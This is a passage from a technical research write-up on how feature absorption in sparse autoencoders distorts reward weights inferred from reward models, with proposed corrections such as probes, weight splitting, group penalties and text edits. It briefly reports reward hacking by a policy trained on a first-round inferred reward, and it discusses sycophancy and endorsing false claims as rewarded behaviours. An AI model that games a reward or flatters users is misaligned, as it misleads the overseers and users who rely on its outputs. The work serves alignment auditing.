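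The core may omit concepts that are important to a reward. A latent's score is its 99th percentile across sampled tokens, so a latent that fires on fewer than 1 percent of them scores zero and can't enter the core. Also, the gradient measures a concept's importance for predicting the next token, which can be low even when the concept earns a large reward. Martin-Linares and Ling used Karvonen and colleagues' full set of measures, which covers more than first letters, but its absorption measure does not.

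### Penalising overlap between latents

Another idea is to penalise similar directions, because an absorbing latent's decoder contains its parent's. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds such a penalty to a TopK SAE,

$$\lambda\sum_{i>j}(d_i\cdot d_j)^2 ,$$

with the aim of changing one feature without disturbing others. In the two-feature model with decoder columns of length 1, absorption of degree $\delta$ adds $\lambda\,\delta^2/(1+\delta^2)$ to the loss, or half of $\lambda$ when it is complete.

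In a real SAE the penalty could be far weaker. The "short" latent in Gemma-2-2B had a cosine of 0.12 with the first-letter probe, so if the parent's decoder pointed exactly along that probe, its squared overlap with the "short" latent would be about 0.014. Raising $\lambda$ enough to matter would also push apart directions that overlap in the model itself, which would introduce new errors into the weights. The penalty also would not prevent the rotated pair of latents that tied weights fail to prevent, because those two directions are orthogonal.

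A uniform penalty on overlap, like the one in the earlier OrtSAE design, may also harm rare latents. *C²R* (2026) gives this as a reason to prefer its own adaptive penalty. In tests of this penalty at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a condition from the paper's theory held for 88.1 percent of absorption pairs. The exceptions were mostly pairs with minimal absorption.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises overlap between the encoder of one top-level latent and the decoder of another. Its purpose is to avoid redundant latents, such as several for "dog". It would not discourage absorption of the kind in the proof, because the parent's encoder and the child's decoder stay orthogonal:

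$$(f_P-\delta f_C)\cdot(f_C+\delta f_P)=\delta-\delta=0 .$$

The child's encoder and the parent's decoder are orthogonal as well, so the penalty is zero at every degree of absorption.

In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) change how the SAE chooses latents instead of adding a penalty. Their Matching Pursuit SAE picks one latent, subtracts its contribution from the activation, and then picks the next to explain what remains. This is meant to keep different levels of a hierarchy separate while allowing overlap within a level. In Cao and colleagues' comparison of four SAE types on GPT-2 Small, it had the best reconstruction but significantly more first-letter absorption than even the TopK SAE.

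The order in which the procedure selects latents may explain the result. Suppose the dictionary contains both the parent's direction and a merged direction, $(f_P+f_C)/\sqrt2$. On the word "short", the activation has an inner product of 1.41 with the merged direction and 1 with the parent's. The procedure therefore picks the merged latent first, which reconstructs the whole activation, so the parent's latent does not fire.

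## Ways to correct the reward estimate when the dictionary absorbs

None of these designs eliminates absorption, and an investigator often has to use an SAE that someone else trained. The investigator can still keep the dictionary and infer the reward differently. Some of the corrections below are published methods, mostly designed for other purposes, and the rest are proposals that follow from the algebra of absorbed weights. No published study appears to have tested any of them on reward weights distorted by absorption.

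### Measuring reward along a probe direction

An investigator with labelled examples of a concept can measure its reward without latents by training a probe for the concept and taking the inner product of the probe's direction with the reward head. Let $u$ be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. If $u$ matches the parent's direction $f_P$, then $w_{\text{head}}\cdot u=b_P$, however the dictionary divides the activation. Nadaf's library includes a published version of this measurement, which extracts a concept's direction from contrasting examples and reports that direction's cosine similarity with the reward head. Probes also tend to detect concepts better than latents do. In the first-letter tests by Chanin and colleagues, no SAE matched the F1 score of a linear probe.

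Finding the right direction is the hard part. A simple probe subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it. In the four-feature toy model, a fifth of the parent's cases also contain the child, so the difference is $f_P+0.2f_C$ and its inner product with the head is $b_P+0.2\,b_C$. If "short" is a full exception to a reward for words that start with S, then $b_C=-b_P$ and the result is $0.8\,b_P$. At the final layer, this inner product is the average reward of S words minus the average reward of other words. Like any comparison of averages, it includes the effect of everything that tends to accompany the concept. Leaving "short" out of the examples removes the $0.2\,b_C$ term. Comparing "short" with other S words then estimates $b_C$, along with the reward for anything else distinctive about that word.

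A probe trained as a classifier has a different weakness. Training finds the direction that best separates the two classes, which may differ from the direction the model adds when the concept is present. Suppose an unrelated concept has a direction $g$ with a cosine of 0.3 with $f_P$. Training can remove the effect of $g$ on the classifier's output by choosing $f_P-0.3g$, which is orthogonal to $g$. If the head gives $g$ a reward of 1 and the parent none, its inner product with this probe direction is −0.3, which wrongly implies a penalty on the parent. Chanin and colleagues trained their probes by logistic regression, so anyone reusing one to measure reward should compare it with the difference in averages.

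### Splitting a latent's weight

A probe gives the parent's reward but leaves the list of latent weights as misleading as before. To correct the list, an investigator could split each decoder-derived weight into two parts:

$$\omega_i=\underbrace{(w_{\text{head}}\cdot u)(u\cdot d_i)}_{\text{parent part}}+\underbrace{w_{\text{head}}\cdot\big(d_i-(u\cdot d_i)\,u\big)}_{\text{remainder}} .$$

The parent part is the reward that the latent carries because its decoder contains the parent's direction. The equation holds for any unit vector $u$. Chanin and colleagues describe a related quantity for detecting absorption, one latent's share of the activation's projection onto the probe. Applying the split to reward weights is a proposal.

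Take a fully absorbing latent with $d=u+c$, where $c$ is the child's direction and is orthogonal to $u$, and let $b_P=1$:

| True reward for "short" itself, $b_C$ | Weight | Parent part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In the first row, the whole weight belongs to the parent, so the apparent preference for "short" disappears. In the last row, the weight is zero, but the remainder shows an exception. The investigator should multiply both parts by the activation before comparing latents, as with whole weights.

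The split is less accurate when the parent and child directions overlap. Suppose $c$ has a cosine of 0.3 with $u$, with $b_P=1$ and $b_C=0$. A latent that has absorbed nothing has $d=c$ and a correct weight of 0, but the split gives it a parent part of 0.3 and a remainder of −0.3, as if the word lowered the reward. A fully absorbing latent has a parent part of 1.3 and the same remainder. In general, the remainder is $b_C$ minus the cosine times $b_P$, whatever the degree of absorption, because absorption only adds multiples of $u$. The split therefore removes the effect of absorption but introduces an error of its own. Correcting that error also requires the child's direction, which the investigator can estimate from labelled examples of the child.

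A noisy probe causes larger errors. Let $u=0.8f_P+0.6n$, where $n$ is a direction unrelated to either concept, and let the concepts again be orthogonal, with $b_P=1$ and $b_C=0$. If $n$ has no effect on reward, the parent part is $0.8\times0.8=0.64$, and about a third of the misattributed reward stays with "short". If $n$ represents something the head rewards, such as general response quality with a reward of 5, the parent part becomes $3.8\times0.8=3.04$ and the remainder becomes −2.04. This could easily happen in practice, since all six concept directions that Nadaf extracted from Skywork pointed towards higher reward.

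Small overlaps also occur by chance among thousands of latents. In their absorption score, Dalili and Mahdavi counted at most three absorbing latents and required each to have a cosine of at least 0.1 with the probe. Chanin and colleagues report that most of the absorbing latents they detected had a cosine between 0.05 and 0.15, so that cut-off would exclude some real cases. A lower cut-off would attribute part of the parent feature to more unrelated latents.

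Both the probe and the split need labelled data, so they cover only concepts the investigator has thought of. SAEs were appealing because they might reveal an objective nobody had listed. One compromise is to take candidate parents from the dictionary, using the decoder direction of a general latent as $u$, since absorption in the toy models left the parent's decoder correct. This would fail in a dictionary with hedging, where the parent's decoder contains part of the child.

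### Looking for absorption without labels

Absorption also changes the SAE's weights. In the toy models, the parent's encoder points along $f_P-\delta f_C$ and its decoder along $f_P$, so the cosine between them is $1/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. The cosine falls from 1 to 0.71 when one child fully absorbs the parent, and to 0.5 when three children do. Chanin and colleagues suggest that this mismatch might help detect absorption, but they leave the idea to future work and warn that the mismatch may have other causes.

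Causes other than absorption also seem to commonly lower the cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) measured this cosine in two public sets of SAEs. The average for Gemma-2-9B was about 0.8 in most layers and about 0.55 in some early ones, and the average for Llama-3.1-8B was well below the Gemma values. A latent with a cosine of 0.71 would therefore not stand out. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found lower cosines for latents that closely resembled another latent, and attributes this to the encoder having to avoid responding to neighbouring features.

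Inspecting the weights, even by comparing latents in pairs, cannot distinguish absorption from two features that really do overlap in the model. In both cases, the decoders overlap while the encoders point partly in opposite directions. Suppose the model has one feature along $f_P$ and another along $(f_P+f_C)/\sqrt2$. An encoder that reads each without interference from the other uses $f_P-f_C$ for the first and $f_C$ for the second, apart from scale. A fully absorbed dictionary has exactly these weights. A search for this pattern can therefore only produce a shortlist to check against text or labels.

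The search would also miss some absorption in SAEs that keep only the largest activations. In these SAEs, other latents often activate more strongly than the parent, which can turn the parent off even if its encoder doesn't subtract the child.

### Penalties that let children share the parent's weight

Investigators who fit the weights can also change the penalty. In the earlier example, an L1 penalty on each weight pulled the rare "short" latent's weight to zero, whether or not there was a real exception. The clean and absorbed codings have the same likelihood, so only the prior can favour one interpretation over the other. A better prior would link the weights of a parent and its children.

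A group penalty charges for the length of the whole group's weight vector, so that the weights tend to become nonzero together. A difference penalty charges for the parent's weight and for how far the child's weight departs from it:

$$0.05\sqrt{\omega_P^2+\omega_C^2}\qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.05\,\big(|\omega_P|+|\omega_C-\omega_P|\big).$$

Chanin and colleagues name group lasso and hierarchical sparse coding, which use penalties of this general kind, as possible remedies for absorption itself. Applying them to reward weights is a proposal. With the same rates as before, full absorption and no intercept, the fits are:

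| True reward on "stone" and "short" | Penalty | Predicted for "stone" | Predicted for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | L1 on each weight | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | Group | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| 1 and 1 | Difference | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 and 0 | L1 on each weight | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | Group | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | Difference | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The difference penalty reproduces the clean coding. It predicts the ordinary case best but misses the exception at this strength. The group penalty predicts the ordinary case less well but, unlike the L1 penalty, gives different answers in the two cases. With either the difference or the group penalty, the reward specific to "short" is the difference between the two weights.

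The investigator must already know which latents belong together. Tree SAEs record these links, but absorption hides them in other dictionaries. A group could also be large, since one SAE had about 79 absorbing latents for a typical letter. Grouping the wrong latents can also create new errors. For example, if the investigator links "agrees with the user's false claim" to "agrees with the user" and has few examples of false claims, the penalty will make endorsing falsehoods appear rewarded, whether or not it is.

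### Predicting the reward of withheld members

Ordinary held-out data can't reveal strict absorption, because the total reward is correct. Withholding every example of a particular child from the fit can reveal it in fitted weights. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains absorption with the pair "India" and "Asia". Suppose a system values mentions of Asia, and an investigator fits the weights to comparisons that never mention India. With a clean dictionary, the fitted reward for Asia also applies to India. With an absorbed one, a penalised fit predicts no reward for India, as it did for "short" when the data never included that word. With $b_P=1$, $b_C=0$ and $\beta=1$ in the Bradley-Terry model, the system would choose a text that mentions India over an otherwise equal one that mentions Brazil 73 percent of the time, but the fitted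 reward would predict 50 percent.

One such miss could mean that the system values India for its own sake. If the predictions for India, Japan and Vietnam all fall short by about the same amount, close to the weight of the "Asia" latent, a shared parent is the better explanation. The investigator should therefore look for clusters in the residuals instead of relying on average error. This test, also a proposal, requires a list of the concept's members but no labelled activations.

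Roboticists have studied a related problem, in which the true reward depends on something missing from the list of features. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, consider a robot arm whose user wants it to carry cups close to the table, when none of the robot's possible objectives includes distance to the table. A robot that only tracks its uncertainty over those objectives will interpret each correction as evidence for one of them. Bobu and colleagues have the robot also estimate how closely the person appears to follow any given objective. If $C_\theta$ is the cost under objective $\theta$, the probability of a human input $h$ is

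$$P(h\mid\theta,\beta)\propto e^{-\beta C_\theta(h)} ,$$

and the robot maintains a joint belief over $\theta$ and $\beta$. If $\beta$ is low for every $\theta$, the person's behaviour looks random under every available objective, which suggests that the list lacks something the person cares about.

This check would miss the simplest form of absorption, because a complete absorbed dictionary can express the true reward exactly, and $\beta$ stays high even though the labels are misleading. If the fit omits the absorbing latents or its data did not include the child, choices involving that child look random, and $\beta$ should be low for them. These inputs may be only a few percent of the data, so the investigator would need to estimate $\beta$ separately for each member of the concept. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a missing feature can pass for slight noise, especially when the set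 of possible objectives is expressive, and a weighted sum of thousands of latents is far more expressive than the motion-planning objectives they tested.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* examines a different mistake, a wrong assumption about how reward leads to behaviour. For instance, most IRL methods assume that people discount the future exponentially, but behavioural research suggests they do so hyperbolically. The paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for the inferred reward function to stay accurate despite such a mistake. Clean and absorbed weights describe the same reward function, so an inference could meet these conditions and still mislead someone who reads the labels.

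### Interventions that separate parent from child

An intervention must change the parent and the child separately, since ablating the whole latent only reproduces its weight. Chanin and colleagues did this for spelling by removing the probe's direction from the "short" latent before ablating it. The same test for reward would ablate the latent with and without that direction and compare the changes in reward. This can add a lot at an earlier layer, because linear attribution predicted causal effects poorly in Nadaf's reward models, but at the final layer it only gives the parent part computed above. A large change may also push the activation outside its normal range. Nadaf's library includes a tool that measures how far a patched activation lies from ordinary ones and flags unreliable cases.

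Editing the text and measuring the change in reward requires neither the dictionary nor the probe. Suppose an investigator replaces "short" with "small" in some responses and with "brief" in others. If the system values only the first letter, "small" leaves the reward unchanged and "brief" lowers it by $b_P$. If it values only the word "short", both replacements lower the reward by $b_C$. The replacements also alter the meaning slightly, so the investigator would need many examples and several substitutes. When the reward model is unavailable, the log-likelihood ratio between the trained and original language models can replace the reward, because the unknown term $Z(x)$ cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt.

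Text edits also work for less artificial concepts. In the agreement example, the investigator could measure how much more reward a response earns for accepting a claim than for rejecting it, first with a true claim and then with a false one. If the difference is the same in both cases, the reward is for agreement in general.

### A narrow posterior and a wrong label

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) infers a probability distribution over reward weights instead of a single estimate, so investigators can also see how certain the inferred reward is. The method pairs a completion from a model trained to avoid toxic text with one from its counterpart without that training, and assumes that the trained model prefers its own completion. The reward is a linear function of the model's averaged internal states, which are held fixed. The method starts with a normal prior centred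 on zero for every weight, updates it with the Bradley-Terry likelihood, and approximates the posterior with an independent normal distribution for each weight.

Bou and colleagues split the data into five rounds and used each round's posterior as the next round's prior. They measured the remaining ambiguity by the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance, which falls as the posterior narrows. On Llama-3.2-1B, the log-determinant was −196 for single-round inference and −897 for sequential inference, with similar accuracy. The variance of the inferred reward rose with an input's distance from the training data (correlation 0.989). When they trained a new model on the reward from later rounds, toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward, whereas training on the first round's reward led to reward hacking.

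The narrowing may partly reflect the approximation. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in five parts, so a difference between the two procedures on the same pairs would have to come from the method. The approximation also treats the weights as independent, so it can't represent two weights whose sum is well known but whose individual values are not. If the true posterior correlation is −0.9, it gives each weight only 19 percent of its true variance.

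Even an exact posterior would not reveal a mislabelled latent. If an investigator uses this method with SAE latents as the features, then under full absorption the weight of the "short" latent converges on $b_P+b_C$, and more data narrow the posterior around that value. The posterior describes uncertainty only about the coefficient, because the label's accuracy is assumed outside the model. Training a new policy on the inferred reward wouldn't reveal the error either, because it tests only the total reward.

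The posterior does help with a latent that never fired in the preference data. The latent's weight keeps its wide prior, so the investigator can see that the data held no information about it. A penalised fit would set the same weight to zero, which the investigator could mistake for evidence that the concept earns no reward.

### Tying latents to named attributes

A more drastic approach is to assign meanings to some latents during training. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) train an SAE-style network on the difference between a reward model's activations for preferred and rejected responses. They reserve one latent for each of seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. One term in the training loss encourages each reserved latent to track a text measurement of its attribute, such as word count. For most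 attributes, a second term uses controlled rewrites to train the latent to move in the right direction when the attribute changes, such as when a response is lengthened. Another latent captures side effects that the rewrites share.

On held-out data, the correlation between a reserved latent and its attribute averaged 0.55. It averaged 0.26 when Liu and colleagues instead trained an ordinary SAE and picked the best-matching latent for each attribute. Without the text measurements, the average correlation for the reserved latents fell from 0.55 to 0.17.

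Supervision of this kind doesn't necessarily prevent absorption. Verbose responses are usually long, so verbosity is close to being a child feature of length. The loss penalises correlation between the verbosity latent and measured length, but this term only affects when the latent fires. It doesn't constrain the latent's decoder, which could still contain the length direction. The penalty may also make the latent less accurate, because an accurate verbosity detector should correlate with length.

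The method of editing is more useful against absorption. BiasReducer leaves the latents' weights alone and changes the reward head. For attribute $a$, it estimates the direction $C_a$ in which activations vary together with the reserved latent $z_a$, and removes some of the head's component along it:

$$w'_{\text{head}}=w_{\text{head}}-\lambda\,\frac{w_{\text{head}}\cdot C_a}{C_a\cdot C_a}\,C_a .$$

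The four-feature toy model shows how this could make an edit more complete. If the parent's latent does not fire on "short", its covariance direction is $f_P-0.07f_C$ up to scale, which is still close to the parent's direction. With $b_P=1$, $b_C=0$ and $\lambda=1$, the edit reduces the reward to less than 0.01 on "stone" and to 0.07 on "short". Setting the latent's weight to zero would leave the full reward of 1 on "short". This benefit is inferred from the formula, since Liu and colleagues did not measure absorption.

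The effect of an edit depended on its direction. Across five reward models and three benchmarks of superficial preferences, single edits along covariance directions raised accuracy by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 percentage points on average, while edits along the latents' decoder directions raised it by at most 0.6 points. In the toy model, the parent's decoder direction would have worked perfectly, so the decoder directions in these networks must differ from the attributes' directions in ways that the toy model doesn't include. Qwen3-4B also had a lower sycophancy score after reinforcement learning with an edited reward model (0.04) than with the original (0.08).

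The drawback is that BiasReducer can't identify attributes beyond the seven. It can select which of them influence the rewards on a new dataset without data on which responses people preferred, but the network's other latents only help with reconstruction, and Liu and colleagues assign them no meaning. A reward for endorsing false claims might appear partly under sycophancy, while an objective unrelated to any of the seven would remain among the unlabelled latents.
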